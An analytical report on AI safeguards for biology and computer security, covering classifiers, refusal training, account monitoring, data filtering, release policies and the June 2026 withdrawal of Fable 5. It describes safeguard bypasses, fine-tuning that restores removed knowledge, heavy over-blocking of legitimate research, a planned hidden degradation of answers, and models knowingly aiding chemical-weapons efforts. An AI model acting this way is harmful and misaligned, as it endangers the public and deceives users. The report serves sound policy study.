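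Taking the best of ten attempts makes a large difference. The best of ten randomly chosen expert scores would on average be at about the 91st percentile (10/11). The model's generation result is lower than that, so it doesn't show that a typical submission was better than a typical expert's. Its prediction result is more impressive, but a scientist with a new problem wouldn't know which of the ten answers to trust. Ten attempts from a model still cost far less than ten experts, so they could be valuable to a laboratory that can test them all.

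Two outside organisations tested one of Anthropic's results in the laboratory. Mythos 5.1 had designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, a common first step towards a drug. Nearly half of the designs attached, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. Anthropic says that on three targets, the designs held on ten times as tightly as the best entries in public design competitions. For one of the three, a protein from the Nipah virus, that comparison covers only designs aimed at the same part of the protein. Another designer's entry, aimed at a different part, held on about as tightly as Mythos's best. Anthropic chose the targets and reported the results.

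Claude's skill in data analysis also has partial outside support. On BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's own test, Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the 76 problems that at least one human expert had solved, and 29.6% of the 23 that none had. On the harder problems, it typically succeeded in only one or two of five attempts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that a similar test from the drug companies Genentech and Roche gave comparable results.

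Independent evidence about danger is stronger in computer security than in biology. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts. Comparing the companies' own cyber scores is much less informative. Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test called CyScenarioBench, but according to a footnote, the two scores come from different tasks.

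In biology, SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights as GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI later corrected one of the scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models in the comparison hadn't. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given other organisations a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers. The reviewers think outside verification is particularly important in this case because Anthropic's judgement relied largely on subjective evidence.

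All these tests measure the models rather than the vetting. To judge the vetting, outsiders would need to know how many applicants each company rejects, how often it removes approved users and why, and whether investigators posing as a plausible laboratory could get in. Neither company appears to have published such figures, or to have compared approved scientists with similar scientists who use the public model, which would show how much research the extra access makes possible.

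## Do the safeguards work, and what do they cost researchers?

Safeguards on hosted models make misuse harder, but determined people still get past some of them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the safeguards stop working. Developers publish much more about the harmless requests they have stopped blocking than about the harmful ones they fail to block. Much of the burden falls on biologists, because their ordinary questions can look like dangerous ones.

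A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that block a request or pass it to a weaker model, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe how developers combine such measures because each is flawed. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, together they miss 1%. The real figure is probably higher, because both safeguards may miss the same innocent-looking requests.

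### Training a model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse partly through human feedback and adversarial training, in which they write attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often as developers improved these methods, but that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

An attacker could have a 50% success rate over ten tries even against a model that resists 93% of attacks, if the tries were independent (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). That model would look fairly safe in a test that made each attack once, but it would give much less protection against someone who kept trying.

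Whether a model refuses also depends on what it is doing. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. Refusals in conversation are therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse when it works as an agent.

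### Adding a classifier

A classifier is separate from the main model, so a developer can retrain it without changing the model. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of rules describing allowed and forbidden content, and trains the classifier on examples based on these rules.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives some of the clearest public figures on how much classifiers help. In an automated test, adding them to a model cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the system by about 24%. A few people still got through every stage of a public challenge Anthropic held afterwards.

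A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed far less computing power. It uses probes on the main model's activations, similar to those Goodfire used on DNA models, so interpretability has helped with safety here, as intended.

### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made its biology classifier much stricter for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. At first the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, because Anthropic hadn't yet found a reliable way to separate the dangerous ones. Blocked requests normally go to a weaker fallback model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and is now Opus 5 for biology requests.

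Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. But most people rarely ask about biology or hacking, so the average doesn't show how often the safeguards affect those who do. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions in these two fields. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" got an answer from the weaker model.

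Anthropic said it accepted so many false alarms because the alternative would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This is a fair argument, since people in other fields got a better model sooner and biologists could still use the previous one.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from inside and outside experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. People can now get help more easily with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

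Fable still passes on many requests about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin by deliberately blocking some requests that are very probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It says Fable isn't yet suitable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure is therefore much more relevant to a student than to a virologist. In September, Anthropic repeated it specifically for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still blocked most biology research.

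One of Anthropic's benchmarks gives a rough idea of what researchers lose. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. A biologist whose requests always fall back to Opus 5 gets the weaker model's performance. The gap in biology could be larger or smaller, because the scores combine different kinds of scientific work and Fable's score includes any biology tasks that its safeguards blocked and Opus 5 handled instead.

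The safeguards also burden researchers in smaller ways. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A harmless question about a document that triggers them can therefore switch the conversation to Opus, where it stays until the user switches back. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but the charge also applies to honest biologists.

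Scientists who qualify for vetted access can avoid most of these limits. The rest have to use a weaker model or another company's.

### False alarms in computer security and AI research

Anthropic reported a similar improvement in computer security when it released Fable 5.1 in September. It said users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allowed people to use Fable to find software flaws, rather than from the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

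Fable 5.1 still passes on requests to write exploits (working attacks on a flaw), to do penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), and to look for flaws in programs without seeing their source code. Security staff do all three for legitimate reasons.

One practitioner told SecurityBrief that terms central to routine defensive work triggered a fallback far more often than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" he believed Anthropic had reported. The 5% was actually the share of all sessions in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly, so a security team could have most of its sessions interrupted even if the figure was accurate. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these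 interruptions.

Stricter safeguards don't always improve safety much. After researchers bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June, Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The behaviour therefore added very little risk, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks it. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, which inconvenienced programmers.

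Some of the people who lost out were AI researchers. Anthropic first planned to give deliberately worse answers to requests about building leading language models, without telling the user. Understanding AI reports that critics feared this would prevent academics from testing the model or doing research in the public interest. Within days Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology.

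A hidden restriction is worse for research than a visible one. A scientist who sees a refusal can record it or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may publish a false measurement of what the model can do.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Take an invented example in which 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

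(h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f),

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. A million requests would include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier would catch 99. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags would be right, or about 1 in 100.

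Now suppose the developer cuts false alarms by 85%. The table compares two ways this could happen, again with invented numbers.

| Per million requests | Original classifier | 85% fewer false alarms, same detection | 85% fewer false alarms, detection falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
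| Share of flags that are right | 1.0% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Fall in total flags | – | 84% | 84% |

Total flags fall by the same amount in both cases, to the nearest percentage point, but the classifier in the last column misses ten times as many harmful requests. If a company reports only how much its fallbacks have decreased, readers can't tell which case applies.

In its August announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful requests the new biology classifier misses, but it says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. There is more evidence in computer security, where two outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's safeguards and the company Gray Swan ran automated tests. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity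 jailbreak. This is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards miss harmful requests, and less severe failures could still matter.

Anthropic has some reason to keep the details private, because knowing exactly what a classifier misses would help attackers. A single miss rate from an outside tester would reveal much less. The rate would depend on which attacks the tester tried, but it would at least show whether loosening the classifier had made it miss more attacks.

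The calculation also shows why falling back to a weaker answer is a sensible response to a flag. If 99 flags in 100 are wrong, closing the user's account each time would mostly punish honest people, whereas a weaker answer would harm them much less.

Several flags from one account would be much stronger evidence than a single flag if the flags were independent. If 1 user in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, a user who triggered three independent flags in three requests would have about a 99% chance of being harmful. But the flags aren't independent, because an honest virologist might trigger the classifier with almost every request. Repeated flags may therefore show only what somebody works on.

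### Monitoring accounts, and users who hide

Developers monitor accounts for patterns that no single request reveals, which requires keeping records. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's reasons for keeping records for 30 days include catching new kinds of attack, detecting abuse spread over several requests, and reducing false alarms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public evidence on this kind of monitoring in biology. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it and hid their location. Some also hid what their work was for. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos.

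In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity, which could help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Investigators looked further because civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. They found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, which later sent biology questions to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

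Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments that would adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest models, which the company judges gave mainly clerical help. This is the best evidence in the report that classifiers can limit harm even when they don't stop a user completely.

The other cases are less encouraging. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the project focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Opus 5 also answers biology requests that are blocked on Fable, so users whose requests are blocked there get less help but can still get a good deal.

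Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference from the classifier. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier was meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Both were trained scientists designing new molecules, mostly with stated medical aims.

A classifier that judges each request on its own would have had trouble with all this work, because the worrying facts were often outside the request: the institute behind the project, the user's hidden location, or other requests from the same source. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* makes the related point that a dangerous project can consist of many tasks that each look innocent. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology needs information about accounts and institutions as well as a filter.

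That conclusion is reasonable, but the cases don't show that anyone was making a weapon, and Anthropic says it doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. Hiding one's location is also weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because scientists in countries without access have to do it to use Claude. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

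Outsiders can't check the cases either, because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries to protect those involved. The company also sells the kind of vetted access it says is needed.

Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until its system for customer-held records was ready. That was a large concession, since Anthropic said in the same month that safe access to biology requires basic record-keeping.

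### What survives in open weights

Classifiers and account monitoring don't protect a downloaded model. The model keeps its refusal training, but Bengio and colleagues note that people have already altered many open models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. Bengio and colleagues also call the methods for reducing these risks immature.

One such method is unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. In several studies, researchers restored the knowledge by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. This suggests that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it.

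At least for language models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding protections after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that excluded documents related to biological threats. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such documents, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so this protection is weaker when a model can search the internet.

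Filtering has other limits. Training collections are so large that developers can't be sure they have found everything harmful, and some knowledge is too useful to remove. A model that knew nothing about software flaws, for example, would write poor code. Bengio and colleagues say filtering seems better at preventing complex harmful abilities, such as helping with weapons, than simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

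Results for open DNA models are mixed. Evo 2's developers reported that leaving viruses out of the training data had made the model poor at predicting how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, so the omission worked on the model as they released it.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then trained Evo 2 further on some of the missing kind of data. The model became better at predicting sequences from human viruses that were not in its training data. It could also identify immune-escaping variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.6). The further training thus restored some capability, but only weakly, and predicting a mutation's effect is far easier than designing a working virus.

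*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge. It also found signs that, despite the filtering, the models had some useful information even before this training. One possible reason is that viruses share many biological patterns with other organisms, so a model can learn about viruses from data on those organisms.

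Withholding data increases the skill and effort needed for misuse but doesn't make it impossible. It is less effective for virus sequences, many of which are in public databases, than for measurements that only a few laboratories have.

If a published model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can't change the copies people already have, even if it deletes the file from its own website, changes the licence or publishes a safer version. Copies can run offline, so the developer may not even know they exist. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate.

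The remaining defences then have to work outside the model. Hindustan Times reports that RAND, an American research organisation, recommends several layers of protection, including screening for the materials an attacker would need. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order no matter which model the customer used to design it.

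## Who decides what is released?

The company that built an AI model usually decides who may use it. The US government can also intervene. In June 2026, it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launching them. For a paper or a training method, the researchers and their employer normally decide, although funders and journals can influence them.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide

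Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lists ability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Other thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and systems that could automate AI research.

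Crossing a threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

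Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It makes no similar promise about a lead in biology, where the argument for pausing unilaterally is quite good. If only one company has a model that can help design a new pathogen, that company can keep the ability from attackers for a while by pausing. Anthropic does promise stronger protections for such a model, and says it may pause in situations the policy doesn't list.

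Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. Other employees look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about releases. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members.

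The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. This rule is sensible because a company that wants to release a model has an interest in arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI that improves itself. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. One with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

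OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI's work on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework, because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later.

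A company should update its rules when it learns more. But OpenAI set the rules, tested the model and judged the result itself, and less than four weeks passed between its first warning and the release.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed. It may remove them to obey the law, to protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. Since July it has had to disclose each removal, and it aims to give a brief reason.

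Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. A model that could help someone make a new biological weapon wouldn't trigger a compulsory review unless it could also automate AI research. However, the trust can demand a review of any report.

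The rules for reviewers are strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost the entire report, and they may publish their disagreements. They also judge whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive too late to affect a release. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

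Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see each report in full, and they can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet this law and the European Union's rules.

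The Anthropic and OpenAI policies are both about models. They contain little about whether a researcher at either company who discovers a cheaper way to train models while working on safety should publish it.

### When safety tools are also the product

Goodfire regularly has to decide what to release, because it sells the kind of research it might publish. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer and chief scientist, reports that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. According to the podcast's host, Goodfire tries to balance its need for business growth against its mission to benefit the public when it decides what to publish and when.

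Some of Goodfire's published results are by-products of the most sensitive kind. In one project, the company separated the weights a model uses to memorise facts from those it uses for more general reasoning. Removing the memorisation weights improved the model's performance on some reasoning tasks.

Another project aimed to stop models making things up. Goodfire trained a probe to detect invented statements, then used the probe's output as a reward in further training. A model trained this way might learn to hide its inventions from the probe. To make that harder, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations the training couldn't change. Its leaders accept that such methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet, but argue that AI is advancing too quickly to leave any possible way to control it unexplored.

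Outsiders can't easily tell why a company like this holds something back. A method that would help a reckless developer would probably also help a competitor, so caution and commercial self-interest are both reasons to withhold it. Publishing has commercial value too, since it shows customers what the company can do. The free database of genetic variants, for example, serves the public and also advertises the company.

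Goodfire could make its choices easier to trust by recording its reasons when it makes them and showing those reasons to an outsider who has promised confidentiality. Anthropic has a similar practice, in which reviewers judge what the company removed from a Risk Report.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a letter about both models from the US Commerce Department. A US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

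*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The letter didn't order Anthropic to cut off American users, but the company switched both models off for everyone.

According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the order followed the Amazon researchers' report on getting round Fable's safeguards, which reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon's interests were mixed, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but also develops its own.

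Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to test Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a way to bypass them across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic argued that if governments withdrew every model with a narrow weakness, companies would have to stop releasing new models. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by law.

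On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a third letter, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

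Anthropic says the classifier it trained in between stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so the department had its own experts on AI testing. If they did think the original safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency order looks weak. But the only account of their opinion comes from Anthropic, and the government may have had evidence it didn't disclose.

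Lutnick signed the original letter, so he was formally responsible for the decision. It is less clear who in the administration judged that the danger justified it. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). No US law required a company to get such approval before releasing a model.

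The government also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to release GPT-5.6 first to only a small group of partners. OpenAI did so after sharing the partners' names with the government, but said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The current proposal would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could produce the same results. The companies writing this standard have products to protect, but an agreed score would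 still have given both sides a more definite basis for their argument in June.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence and is much faster than writing a general rule. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

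Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely wasn't an export if the user didn't receive the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators didn't think Commerce already had this power. The regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

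Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lifting the controls ended the immediate disruption but didn't by itself settle whether Commerce had that authority.

Reddie thinks export controls are a blunt tool for hosted models. They were designed for things that cross a border, but people around the world can use a hosted model without it leaving its servers. The government's best defence is that it had no better tool. If Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable attack power stations, waiting for Congress to design a proper procedure would have been reckless. That possibility justifies having an emergency power, but not using it without telling the company what the danger is.

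The government also has a role in Anthropic's access programme for life scientists, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether officials approve individual applicants. A rejected scientist would need to know this, because appealing a company's customer-service decision is different from appealing a government's security decision.

### European law and an American promise

The European Union has clearer powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model and test it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any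 model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Companies can release even these models without the Commission's approval.

The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A university can therefore train a model on DNA and study it without following the Act, but the exemption doesn't cover a product based on that model that a company later sells.

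These exemptions spare ordinary science much paperwork. They also leave many decisions about by-products largely outside the Act. A paper that explains a new training method isn't an AI model, so the Commission can't withdraw it, and researchers may discover an unexpected ability in the laboratory long before anyone sells the model.

In the United States, the main new agreement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it.

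An external auditor could still be useful, particularly at companies that have published less about their procedures than Anthropic has. Its usefulness depends largely on whether it can see unpublished test results and report a disagreement to the public. The accord doesn't give the government power to block a release, so it wouldn't have strengthened the legal basis for the June order.

### When scientists set their own limits

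Biologists have argued for much longer about who should control dangerous research. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could safely resume.

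They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier work, scientists would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and they would put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on these ideas. Scientists funded by the NIH had to follow them, and many private companies did so voluntarily.

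Asilomar shows that experts can restrain themselves quickly when they all take a danger seriously, but conditions were unusually favourable. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. The organisers also left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, so the scientists decided how to avoid accidents but not how to prevent deliberate misuse.

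The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was unwilling to leave the decision to scientists. In 1976 it temporarily halted some of this research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a panel of local residents, who spent several months questioning scientists on both sides. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with a few more safeguards than the NIH required, and the council agreed.

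### The bird-flu papers

By 2011 biologists had a formal advisory board for dangerous research, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. It considered two studies of H5N1 bird flu only after the research teams had finished their experiments and sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. The NIH had helped to fund both projects.

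In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. It had no power to enforce this, but the journals agreed to wait while governments looked for a way to give the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. No workable system emerged. Flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause lasted about a year.

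The board met again in March 2012 and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The results looked less alarming in the revised papers, partly because they made clear that Fouchier's ferrets hadn't died after catching the virus through the air. Board members also heard that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Michael Osterholm, who was in the minority, complained that officials had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. Both papers appeared within a few months.

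A panel should change its mind when it gets better information, so the reversal isn't necessarily evidence of bad judgement. The larger problem was that the review came too late. By December, the teams, the journals' reviewers and some other scientists already knew the details, so the only practical choices were to publish or to try to keep a secret that many people shared. Reviewing the projects before they started would have left more choices.

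In this dispute, before the argument over Fable 5, governments had already stretched export controls to cover scientific information, with an equally uncertain legal result. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement the next year, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the main question.

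### How far do today's biology rules reach?

The United States responded to the bird-flu dispute by reviewing more research before it began. Its most detailed policy, issued by the White House science office in May 2024, applied to federally funded work on dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists and their institutions had to identify risky projects early, and the funding agency had to review any that might produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

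The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an executive order requiring the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or helps it spread. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. This left universities with detailed rules that the government intended to change and a broadly defined funding suspension.

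Neither the policy nor the order does much to control AI research. The 2024 policy encouraged but didn't require institutions to oversee purely computational work, such as building a model that could design a pathogen. The 2025 order is mainly about experiments on pathogens and toxins. Both are enforced through federal funding, so they have little effect on a private company that pays for its own research. Separate laws restrict who may possess certain pathogens, regardless of who funds the work, but those laws don't cover computer models.

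To address part of this gap, the order called for a strategy within 180 days to govern dangerous research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws if existing ones were too weak. Until such laws exist, a company that trains a powerful biological model can largely decide for itself whether to publish the weights.

Journals have less influence over what AI researchers release than they had over the bird-flu papers. AI researchers usually put a paper online before a journal reviews it, and companies publish many of their results on their own websites. By the time an editor asks for a dangerous detail to be removed, thousands of people may already have read it.

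### Who should decide?

Each possible decision-maker has something the others lack.

| Decision-maker | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Legitimacy |
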